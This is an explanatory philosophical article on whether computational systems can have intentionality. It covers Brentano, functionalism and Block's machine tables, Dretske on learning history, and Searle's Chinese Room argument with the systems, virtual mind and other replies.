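# Can computational systems have intentionality? Searle, Block and Dretske on programs, functional organisation and learning history

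## What are intentionality, computation and functionalism?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a wish for rain, but a stone does not. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have argued over whether a computer could literally understand a sentence or believe that it is raining, or could only behave as if it did. John Searle (1932–2025) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Ned Block argued that a system might share the whole causal organisation of a human mind and still lack mental states. Fred Dretske argued that a system has reasons of its own only if it acquired them through its own learning. All three used a small set of technical terms, some of which do not mean what they seem to mean.

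### Being about something

Suppose Maria believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Tom believes that Sydney is, and Tom's small daughter believes that Father Christmas lives at the North Pole.

Maria's belief is true and Tom's is false, but Tom's is still about Sydney. It can be false only because it represents Sydney as being a certain way, and Sydney is not that way. The daughter's belief is odder because Father Christmas doesn't exist, yet she believes something definite about him (that he lives at the North Pole and not, say, in Lapland). The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, and it determines what would make the belief true.

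The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, and cases like the daughter's puzzled him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts his observation that an ordinary relation can hold only between things that exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but someone can think of a thing that doesn't exist. Brentano concluded that nothing physical has this feature, which directly challenges anyone who hopes to build a thinking machine or believes that brains are physical.

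Two thoughts about the same object can differ in content. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus, but a person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Desires also have content, but they do not aim at truth. Getting chocolate satisfies a desire for chocolate rather than making it true. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates this difference between desires and beliefs. A desire is like a shopper's list, because if the basket does not match the list, the shopper has made the mistake. A belief is like a list that a detective makes of what the shopper buys, because if that list does not match the basket, the detective should correct the list.

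Intentional states include fearing that a train has left and remembering last week's train, as well as intending to catch one. Intentionality therefore has no special connection to doing things on purpose, even though the word resembles "intention".

Consciousness is a separate matter from intentionality. In *Functionalism and qualia*, Speaks (2006) uses "qualia" for the aspects of a mental state that contribute to what it is like to be in that state, such as the way a bad toothache feels. A mental state can seem to have feeling without intentionality, or intentionality without feeling. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) counts undirected anxiety as a mental state with no intentionality, though it feels like something. The belief that 5 is a prime number has a content, but some philosophers doubt that it feels like anything. Philosophers dispute how separate feeling and intentionality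 are. In later work, Searle held that a state must be available to consciousness to count as mental at all, while Dretske tried to explain felt qualities as a kind of representation. An argument that a machine feels nothing needs a further premise connecting feeling to intentionality before it can show that the machine's states are about nothing.

### Borrowed meaning

Suppose a walker finds a bridge down, thinks "the bridge has collapsed", and writes those words on a card for the next person. Her thought and the card have the same content, but they seem to have it in very different ways.

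The marks on the card might have meant something else, or nothing, had English developed differently. They mean what they do because people use them to express a particular thought. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The walker's thought does not seem to depend on anyone interpreting it. Aboutness that a state has without getting it from an interpreter is called original intentionality (Searle's word is "intrinsic"). The distinction is partly a defence of Brentano. Sentences are not mental, yet they are about things, sometimes things that do not exist, so a defender of his view has to treat their aboutness as secondary and dependent.

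Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, because natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. The distinction still helps to frame the question about machines. When a computer prints "the bridge has collapsed", does something in the machine give those words their meaning, as the walker's thought gave meaning to her card, or does everything inside the machine have only derived meaning, like the ink on the card?

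Searle thinks that a computer's symbols are about something only for the people who write its programs and use its results. He compares computers to automatic doors. People say that a door knows when to open, and he explains that we naturally attribute our own intentionality to tools because they are extensions of our purposes.

### Rules for shapes

A program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes alone, which is what Searle means when he calls a program "formal". The shapes and the rules for handling them are the syntax, and the symbols' meanings are their semantics.

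A very small program shows the difference. To add two numbers written as strokes, delete the plus sign and close the gap:

||| + || becomes |||||

Even someone who has never heard of numbers can follow this rule, because it doesn't mention them. It works as addition because we read each row of strokes as the number of strokes in it. But we could instead read a row of n strokes as 2 to the power of n, and the plus sign as "times". The same rule, applied to the same marks, would then work as multiplication. Rows of three, two and five strokes would stand for 8, 4 and 32, and 8 times 4 is 32.

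People can run programs too. In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", his term for a person with written instructions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, the person does not need to know how to play chess, or even that the strings of letters and digits going in and out are chess moves.

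A machine that works only by the shapes of symbols can still do complex jobs. In 1936 Turing described an abstract device that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, then writes or erases a symbol, moves the tape and changes its internal state, all according to a fixed table. One such device, given the right instructions, can carry out any procedure that any other such device can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes modern digital computers as physical versions of this device. The dispute is therefore about whether handling symbols makes them mean anything to the system, not whether it can produce impressive results.

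### A machine with two states

The tables that govern such devices can be very short. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block uses one for a machine with two internal states, S1 and S2, that sells a drink for 10 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

| Coin put in | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Give nothing; go to S2 | Give a drink; go to S1 |
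| 10 cents | Give a drink; stay in S1 | Give a drink and 5 cents; go to S1 |

If the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in 5 cents, the customer gets nothing and the machine goes into S2. If the customer then puts in another 5 cents, the machine dispenses a drink. If the second coin is a 10-cent piece instead, it dispenses a drink and 5 cents in change. The machine returns to S1 in both cases.

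It is tempting to call S2 the state of having received 5 cents. But the table contains no such description. It gives only what each coin leads to, and that is all there is to being S1 or S2. One can even write the definition without using the names of the states. A device is in S1 if and only if there are two states, x and y, such that:

- in x, a 5-cent coin produces no output and puts the device into y, while a 10-cent coin produces a drink and leaves it in x;
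- in y, a 5-cent coin produces a drink and puts the device into x, while a 10-cent coin produces a drink and 5 cents and puts it into x;
- the device is now in x.

The definition still mentions coins, drinks and causal relations, but it no longer uses the names "S1" and "S2". It defines both states together, because S1 can't be specified without mentioning the state that a 5-cent coin leads to. This way of defining several terms together goes back to the logician Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis applied it to mental terms in 1972. The pattern it captures, of causal relations among inputs, internal states and outputs, is the system's functional organisation.

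The states x and y could be the upper and lower positions of a steel lever, high and low voltages in a memory chip, or the two sides of a card that a clerk behind a hatch turns over whenever the table requires it. Each of these arrangements implements the table (philosophers also say "realises"), provided that the coins cause the right changes of state and the right outputs. Block allows that the two states could in principle be non-physical, as long as their natures connected them to each other and to the coins and drinks in the right way.

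### Minds as functional organisation

Functionalism defines mental states in this way. Something is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an admittedly simplistic theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning.

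In the computational form that Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, the role is a place in a machine table. Any creature with a mind fits some suitable table, and each type of mental state it has is identical with one of the table's states. Block illustrates the idea crudely by treating S1 as the drinks machine's desire for a 10-cent coin and S2 as its desire for a 5-cent coin. Functionalists claim that a vastly more complicated table would yield real desires on the same principle, though none of them believes that a drinks machine wants anything. Most functionalists have since kept Putnam's guiding idea but given up one detail. The drinks machine is in exactly one state at a time, whereas a person wants, fears and believes many things at once, so they prefer to define the states jointly, by Lewis's method, from a whole psychological theory.

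Functionalism was appealing partly because it fixed problems with behaviourism, the view that a mental state is simply a disposition to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. A belief's effects depend on the believer's other states, just as the effect of a 10-cent coin depends on whether the machine is in S1 or S2. Functionalists include those other states in their definitions of mental states. They also treat mental states as real causes of behaviour, whereas the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle treated them as mere summaries of what a person would do.

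The other rival was the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. This seems to imply that a creature without such fibres cannot be in pain, however it behaves and however its insides work. But functionalism implies that if a Martian has a silicon-based state that plays the role of pain, the Martian is in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it made functionalism attractive to people who believed that minds are physical but saw no reason why they should all be made of the same material.

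The argument cannot rest on differences in material alone. Objects of wood, metal and glass can all have the same temperature, and temperature is still a physical property, because the molecules in each object have the same average energy of motion. Block's challenge is therefore to find a physical property that all possible realisations of a given machine table share and that nothing else has. It is hard to see what that property could be when the realisations are as different as the lever, the chip and the clerk.

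A program can run on many kinds of hardware, so if mental states are computational states, a computer with the right program has them even without a brain. Searle uses the term "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really understands, rather than merely simulating understanding. Someone could accept strong AI and still deny that human thinking is computation.

Another of Block's examples shows how bold functionalism is. It uses a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. If we define pain from this theory as we defined S1 above, it would be easy to build a machine that fits the definition, with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states related in the required way. Hardly anyone would think that the machine was in pain. A functionalist can agree, but claims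 that for some much richer theory, whatever fits the definition really is in pain.

### Program, organisation and past

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does better the more often the interrogator is wrong, and Turing suggested that doing well in this game should settle whether the machine is intelligent.

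Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends only on its answers. Even if the answers are as good as anyone could wish, one can still ask whether running the right program is enough for the machine to understand what it prints. Searle argues that it is not, using the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters, without understanding the questions.

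Whether the right functional organisation is enough for a mind is a different question from whether the right program is enough, though the two are easy to confuse. A functional description can cover the light that reaches an eye and the movements of a hand as well as symbols, in as much detail as one likes, down to single nerve cells. A philosopher could agree with Searle about programs and still think that a system with all of those causal relations must have a mind. Block tests this view by imagining the population of China linked by radio to duplicate the functional organisation of one human brain for an hour.

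A system's program and its functional organisation both concern how it works now, not how it came to work that way. Block gives a reason to think that its past matters too. A newly created cell-for-cell copy of you would have the same functional organisation as you. But while you may remember your bar mitzvah, the copy cannot, however vivid its impression of the day, because it never had one. If arguments by Putnam and Saul Kripke are right, even the belief that water is wet requires some causal connection with water. Block sets such cases aside by limiting functionalism to mental states that do not depend in this way on anything outside the person. Dretske made the past central to his theory. He held that a system's internal states give it reasons of its own only if its own learning put them in control of its behaviour because of what they indicate about the world. The new copy has learned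 nothing, so on this view its internal states would not yet give it such reasons.

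## What does the Chinese Room argument claim?

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle used these programs as his example in 1980 because he was more familiar with them than with similar projects. He did not think his argument depended on their details, and he meant it to apply to any computer simulation of a human mental ability.

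Schank's programs could answer questions about details missing from a story. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying or leaving a tip. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second. Both stories leave this out, but people know what usually happens in restaurants. Schank's programs printed the same answers because his team had given the computer a "script", a store of general information about restaurants.

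Supporters of strong AI claimed that a machine running such a program literally understood the story, and that the machine and its program explained how people understand stories. Searle thought that Schank's work supported neither claim, though he added in a note that he was not attributing them to Schank. Schank did write that his program understood stories, but in a technical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that the program could create a linked causal chain representing what took place in a story. We can check whether a program does that without a thought experiment, but Searle was asking whether a computer understands a story in the sense in which he understands English. He had no objection to "weak AI", his name for the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

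### A man with three batches of symbols

Searle suggests that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if your own mind worked on the theory's principles. Schank's computer follows rules about the shapes of symbols, so Searle imagines following such rules himself.

Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The third comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols to the first two batches and specify which shapes he should hand back in response to which. The people outside have names for everything he handles, but he does not know these names.

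| What the man has in front of him | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| The first batch of symbols | The script |
| The second batch | The story |
| The third batch | The questions |
| The symbols he hands back | The answers |
| The rules in English | The program |

They also give him English stories and ask him about them in English, and he answers as any native speaker would. After a while he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody reading his Chinese answers can tell them from a native speaker's. He answers the English questions because he understands them, but he answers the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

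The English half of the story makes the comparison fair. The man gives good answers in both languages, but he knows what "hamburger" means and has no idea what the Chinese symbols mean. Since he has the same brain in both cases, a lack of intelligence can't explain why he doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle concludes that he would understand nothing of the Chinese stories. He argues that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he thinks the computer, like him with Chinese, has no understanding at all, rather than the partial understanding he has of German.

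Searle is more cautious about the claim that the program explains human understanding. In the room, the program runs without any understanding, so running it cannot be sufficient for understanding. Searle admits he has not proved that running a program plays no part in his understanding of English, but says nobody has given the slightest reason to believe that it does. Someone could therefore accept everything in the thought experiment and still think that people understand language partly by running programs.

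Some early critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing, so they have meanings whether or not the man knows them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that this meaning is only derived, since it depends on people such as the Chinese speakers outside the room. The symbols would have the same derived meaning lying in a drawer. He wanted to know whether running the program produces any original intentionality.

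Others before Searle had imagined looking inside a supposedly thinking machine and finding nothing that thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several antecedents. Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a machine that could think and perceive until a visitor could walk into it, as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. In Turing's paper machine, a person does a computer's work. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, and the hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

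Each student in the stadium did such a small part of the work that nobody would expect any one of them to understand the sentence. Searle imagines doing all of the work himself, so that he can report from his own experience whether it produces any understanding.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow argument, which stays close to the story, from Searle's larger claims about meaning. By "a program for Chinese" it means a program for conversing fluently in Chinese. The narrow argument then runs roughly as follows:

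1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" is needed because the man could take evening classes and come to understand Chinese, but not because he ran the program. The argument also does not require that anyone has written such a program, only that if someone did, a person could run it without understanding Chinese.

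The conclusion follows if "any system that runs it" includes the man, and Searle's critics have mostly disputed this. His paper appeared with 27 commentaries, and the reply he met most often was that the man is only part of the system that runs the program, so the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Other critics grant that nothing in the room understands Chinese but think a computer with a robot body, or one that simulated a brain neuron by neuron, might.

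A smaller group of critics disputes Searle's claim that he could run the program without understanding Chinese. Mark Sprevak objects to the assumption that any system can run any program. Larry Hauser, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criticises the step from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing". He compares it to Descartes's step from clearly imagining himself existing without his body to the conclusion that he could exist without it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man in the room may be an exception.

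But the man's ignorance shows in what he cannot do, as well as in how things seem to him. If he were shown a hamburger and a teapot, he could not pick out the symbol for either. He is fluent in English but could not translate a word of the story into it. If he does understand Chinese without knowing it, that understanding is connected to almost nothing else he can do. Critics who look for the understanding somewhere other than in the man have the more promising objection.

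### From syntax to semantics

The narrow argument is about one man and one language. In 1984, in his book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle gave a more general argument, meant to explain why the man fails. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough by itself to produce it.
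4. So programs by themselves are not minds, and are not enough to produce them.

The first premise follows from the definition of a program. Searle had already given an example for the second in 1980. A belief is the belief that it is raining because of its content. It has no particular shape, since people can express it in many different sentences and languages.

The Chinese Room supports the third premise. The man has all the rules and all the symbols, so he has all the syntax anyone could give him, yet he has no idea what the symbols mean. The premise is also plausible on other grounds. A logician who invents an artificial language lists its symbols and the rules for combining them, and then has to supply an interpretation separately. The rules do not determine the interpretation, just as the rule for combining rows of strokes does not determine whether it represents addition or multiplication.

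Searle was inconsistent about how much support the premise needs. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he calls it a "simple logical truth". In a passage that Dennett (1987) quotes in *Fast Thinking*, Searle describes the Chinese Room as a parable meant to remind us of something rather obvious. A logical truth would not need the thought experiment as evidence, but if the premise does need it, any doubt about what the thought experiment proves is also a doubt about the premise.

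This matters because Searle sometimes argued in the opposite direction, from the third premise to the man's failure to understand Chinese. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett claimed that he had already shown all three premises to be false on the interpretation that the argument needs. Searle replied that Dennett had not shown this and had mistaken an argument about meaning for one about consciousness. Searle said that the man does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, because the program's syntax is not sufficient for understanding a language. That reply would also answer Hauser, but it uses the third premise to establish that the man does not understand, so his failure to understand can't then be independent evidence for the premise.

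### Is a running program only syntax?

Many critics accept that syntax alone does not produce meaning, but deny that a computer running a program is only syntax. Dennett points out that a program printed on paper and left on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. Such a program cannot produce a mind either, but that is irrelevant to strong AI, which is a thesis about running programs. A running program is a physical process in which one state causes another.

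David Chalmers made the same point in 1996 with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd, because people make crumbly cakes by following recipes. The mistake is to infer that if written instructions lack a property, the result of carrying them out must lack it too.

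Margaret Boden, another critic, argued in 1988 that programs are not pure syntax. A program makes a machine do things, and she thought that this gave it "a toehold in semantics", although this meaning is causal and not the kind by which a word denotes a thing. For example, an instruction that makes a computer fetch whatever is stored at a certain place in its memory has a real connection with that place, however anybody interprets the instruction. But this does not connect the computer with hamburgers. To make that connection, most critics who argue this way add causal links between the computer and the outside world.

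Searle had the beginnings of an answer in his 1980 paper. He wrote that when a program runs, its formal properties have no causal power except to produce the next stage of the program. The machine may have many other causal powers, but the same program could run on something without them. In 2010 he restated the point: "same implemented program" picks out a class of systems regardless of what they are made of. So even in 1980 he was talking about running programs, and asking what all the systems that run a given program have in common.

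This gives him a reasonable reply to the parody. A cake recipe calls for flour and eggs, so everyone who follows it uses ingredients that can make a cake crumbly. A program doesn't call for any particular material. It can run on silicon chips or water pipes, or a man can carry it out with a pencil, so no one material is sure to be present every time.

But the reply changes the first premise from the claim that programs are syntactic to the claim that all the systems running a program share only syntax. A functionalist will reject that, because those systems also share a pattern of causes and effects, in which each state brings about the next and a different input would have brought about a different state. Marks on a page have no such pattern, so the fact that they mean nothing by themselves does not settle whether the pattern could be enough for meaning. Searle's evidence that it could not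 is the man in the room, who carries out the whole pattern and understands nothing. So the general argument depends on the thought experiment after all, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that any understanding would belong to something other than the man.

Dennett also stressed how much a running program can do. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he noted that a computer can actually control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it. By his account, Searle had even agreed that a computer could in principle control all of a human body's activities. Searle replied that two systems can have the same effects while working on quite different internal principles, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. That is true, but it leaves open which internal principles matter for understanding.

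Dennett and Searle disagree on that question. Dennett believes that reorganising how an object's states lead to one another is what could give it a mind. He allows that perhaps only organic brains could run the right programs, but only because other hardware might be too slow to guide a body through a changing world. Searle believes that the brain produces intentionality through causal powers beyond the running of any program.

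### Machines that could think

Searle held that machines can think, although readers often take him to have argued that they cannot. He ended his 1980 paper with a series of questions designed to make his view clear.

Searle denies that something could think solely because it was a computer with the right program. He says a machine can obviously think, because we are such machines. A man-made machine could think too, in his view, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and perhaps also if it worked on different chemical principles. He also considers it trivially true, in one sense, that a digital computer could think, because he supposes that our brains can be described as running any number of programs, and we think.

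Searle held that brains cause consciousness by specific processes, still largely unknown, and that any other system would need the relevant causal powers to do the same. He thought an artefact with those powers could think, whatever it was made of. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied believing that being made of transistors instead of neurons would prevent a computer from being conscious.

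These concessions limit what the argument can prove about any actual computer. In 1980 Searle said that a programmed computer does not understand even partially. But the Chinese Room, if it works, shows only that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand. To reach Searle's conclusion, we must also assume that the computer's circuits cannot produce understanding on their own. Most people would readily accept this about the computers of 1980, but the thought experiment does not establish it.

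### Two replies that Searle dismissed quickly

Searle thought that two common objections missed the point, and gave each of them a single paragraph.

According to the other minds reply, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so if a computer does equally well, anyone who credits other people with understanding should credit the computer with it too. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they have minds. He argues that it cannot be just computation and its output, because those can occur without understanding. He adds that people who study the mind take it for granted that minds exist and that we can know about them, as physicists do with physical objects.

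Taking this for granted may be harmless with people, but critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ask what we should do about extraterrestrials who talk as well as we do. If we accept conversation as good enough evidence from them, we need a reason to refuse it from a robot, and presuppositions about our own species do not provide one. Searle's remarks about animals supply part of an answer. He says we credit dogs and apes with intentional states because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are visibly made of the same sort of stuff as us. An extraterrestrial might meet only the first condition, yet Searle allows that Martians with quite different brains could have intentionality. He says they would need the right causal powers, but he cannot say how we could find out whether they had them.

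Another objection concerns evolution. If a creature that understands and a creature that merely processes symbols would behave alike in all circumstances, natural selection cannot favour the one that understands, so it is unclear why understanding evolved. This objection is weaker than it looks, because selection works only on the variations that actually arise. If the brains that happened to produce the right behaviour also caused understanding, then understanding would have spread along with the behaviour. Understanding could also help cause the behaviour even if something else could have caused it, just as steam drives a steam locomotive although electricity could have been used instead.

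According to the many mansions reply, even if Searle is right that intentionality requires causal processes that digital computers lack, engineers may one day build devices that have those processes, and that will be artificial intelligence. Searle says he has no real objection, except that this makes strong AI trivial by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. He was challenging the precise thesis that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements.

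That answer leaves out positions between the precise thesis and the trivial one. In a 2002 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt granted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding. This thesis could turn out to be false, so it is not trivial, and they thought that existing programs had already confirmed it. Ray Kurzweil, writing in the same year, agreed with Searle that existing computers did not understand language, but he expected that future machines using massively parallel methods would. If those methods are still programs, Searle's argument applies to them as much as to Schank's. Simon and Eisenstadt have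 a better case, because their computers learn to connect words with things they detect through sensors. But the man in the room was given no such connections, and anyone who relies on them gives up the claim that Searle attacked, that the program is enough by itself.

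## Could the whole system understand when the man does not?

Many defenders of strong AI argue that the man in the Chinese Room does not understand the stories, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored Chinese symbols and the paper on which he does his working. They compare the man to a computer's processor, which carries out instructions but which nobody supposes understands anything by itself. This argument is called the systems reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Block among the first to make it.

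The man himself contributes little. The answers depend on the rules and the stored symbols, so they would stay the same if another man took over. Boden also pointed out that the man is a conscious agent and a processor is not, so the story leads us to take the point of view of a component that would not normally have one. She thought it unsurprising that we cannot see the whole system from there.

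### Learning the rules by heart

Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and the stored symbols and does all the working in his head. He could then work outdoors, without the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand any either, because it is just a part of him.

Searle was embarrassed to give even this answer, because he thought it absurd that some bits of paper and a man who understands no Chinese could together understand it. But "bits of paper" makes the system sound too small. Rules that let someone pass for a native speaker on any subject would have to draw on a vast amount of information about restaurants, families, weather and everything else people talk about. Some philosophers also count paper as part of a person's mind in other cases, such as the example of Otto, a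 man who has lost much of his memory and makes up for it by writing things down in notebooks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this comparison can also help Searle. If Otto can keep an ability by moving information out of his head, the man should gain whatever abilities the room had by moving its information into his own head. So if the man and the paper together understood Chinese, he should understand it once he has memorised what is on the paper, but he doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply therefore have to say that the man now contains an understanding of Chinese that is not his.

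Some of them do say this. In the version Searle discusses, the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, which have little to do with each other. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

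This describes what the man knows about the symbols. The two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows any more than the man does, so Searle cannot simply assert that it doesn't. He argues that the systems reply also begs the question. He says his opponents credit the subsystem with understanding only because its answers would fool native speakers, and he designed the example to show that this is not enough.

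Searle is right that good answers alone do not prove his critics' case, but they have less to prove than he does. He offers the room as a counterexample to strong AI, so he has to show that nothing in it understands, while his critics only have to find a candidate for understanding that he has not ruled out.

Searle also thinks that the systems reply has absurd consequences. At some level of description, a stomach has an input, an output and any number of programs in between. If that were enough for understanding, stomachs, hearts and livers would understand. Searle does not accept that the room differs from the stomach because it processes information and the stomach processes food. To the man, the Chinese symbols carry no more information than food does, and the programmers could treat his digestion as information too. Searle also rejects the AI researcher John McCarthy's claim that machines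 as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If thermostats and livers have minds, he argues, a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

Defenders of the systems reply do not have to accept any of this. Strong AI concerns only the right programs, and a stomach can't hold a conversation. To read last night's digestion as a sensible Chinese answer to a question about hamburgers, someone would have to know the question, think of the answer and then invent a code to match, and would need a new code for the next question. The people outside the room read every answer as ordinary written Chinese, so the good sense of the answers does not come from them. But Searle's complaint does mean that defenders have to explain which programs are the right ones, and they cannot just say "the ones that pass the Turing test", because he disputes that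 test.

### From the man to everything in him

Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that Searle's conclusion does not follow from what he says about the man, although Copeland thinks the conclusion is true of Schank's program. He reduces the original argument to a single step: handling symbols does not enable the man to understand Chinese, so it does not enable the system to understand Chinese. He compares this with arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never done so. Copeland does agree that the systems reply, as Searle reports it, begs the question.

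The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, discusses a later version of this comparison, in which the clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation might. Damper objects that the law creates organisations to act in place of individuals, so they are nothing like the room. That is true, but the example only has to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. Damper makes a better point when he says that the systems reply already includes Copeland's criticism, if we take the reply to claim only that the system *could* understand. That version of the reply is also the easiest to defend.

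When the man memorises the rules, the system becomes part of him, which changes the argument. Copeland grants that the argument is then valid if we add the premise that no part of a person can do something the person cannot do, which he calls the Part-Of principle. Searle never defends this principle, and as a general claim it is false, because a man's tooth can fit inside a matchbox even though the man can't.

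Copeland's own counterexample is closer to the case of understanding. He imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man and wire his brain to a keyboard and screen. They imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of past and future. The formulas appear on the screen but mean nothing to the man. He cannot prove any of them, although a part of him can. Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems without realising it. But then the man's denial that he can prove them would not be evidence that he can't, and Searle relies on the same kind of denial when the man in the room says that he understands no Chinese.

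Damper calls this sort of scenario wildly imaginative and totally implausible. Searle can hardly object on those grounds, since no human being could memorise a program for fluent Chinese either. Copeland gave a more ordinary example in a 2002 paper, in which parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. Someone might doubt that the brain literally solves equations, so the kidnapping is the clearer case.

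The two cases do differ, because the kidnapped man plays no part in running the program, while Searle's man knowingly carries out every step. So Searle might replace the Part-Of principle with a narrower one: if a person knowingly carries out every step of a process, then any understanding the process produces is that person's. The examples of teeth and theorems don't count against this principle, but it needs a separate argument, and many of Searle's critics think it is false.

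### A second mind in the same head

Searle set out to imagine his own mind working as it would if strong AI were true. The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 2002 that the man who memorises the rules is not in that situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland thought Searle was really asking what it would be like to consciously run, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. Strong AI does not imply that the man would share that other mind's understanding, because he is only implementing it.

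A computer can run a program that imitates a second computer with its own files and password. The first computer does all the computing, but its word processor may be unable to open a document stored on the second. So one system can be contained in another and depend on it for every operation, yet hold information that the larger system cannot access. Searle's claim that the Chinese subsystem is just part of the English one therefore does not settle much.

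According to the virtual mind reply, running a program might create a new agent, distinct from the man and from the whole collection of man, rules and paper. Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Defenders of this reply claim only that the running program might bring about some understanding of Chinese, whoever it belongs to, so they don't have to show, as defenders of the systems reply do, that the whole collection is the sort of thing that can understand. Tim Maudlin took up the idea in 1989, writing that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds existing at the same time, and had not adequately answered this criticism.

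The philosopher David Cole developed the reply by filling in the conversation, which Searle had left vague. A program that could pass the toughest Turing test would have to answer personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The man in the room would hand out answers that were not his own and did not describe him. Apart from how hard he works, his character and beliefs don't affect what the answers say. Cole concludes that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the man.

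In 1991 Cole added a case in which a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Suppose the Chinese answers describe a childhood in Chengdu and a dislike of fish, and include a denial of knowing any Korean. The Korean answers describe a childhood in Busan and a love of fish, and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. If both sets of answers come from real minds, there must be two minds, because one mind can't both know Chinese and not know it. Cole argues that neither is the man, who knows neither language. They can't both be the whole system, since two things identical with the system would be identical with each other. Nothing about the system favours one over the other, so it seems that neither is the system. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them, as two characters in a video game are distinct from the console that runs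 the game.

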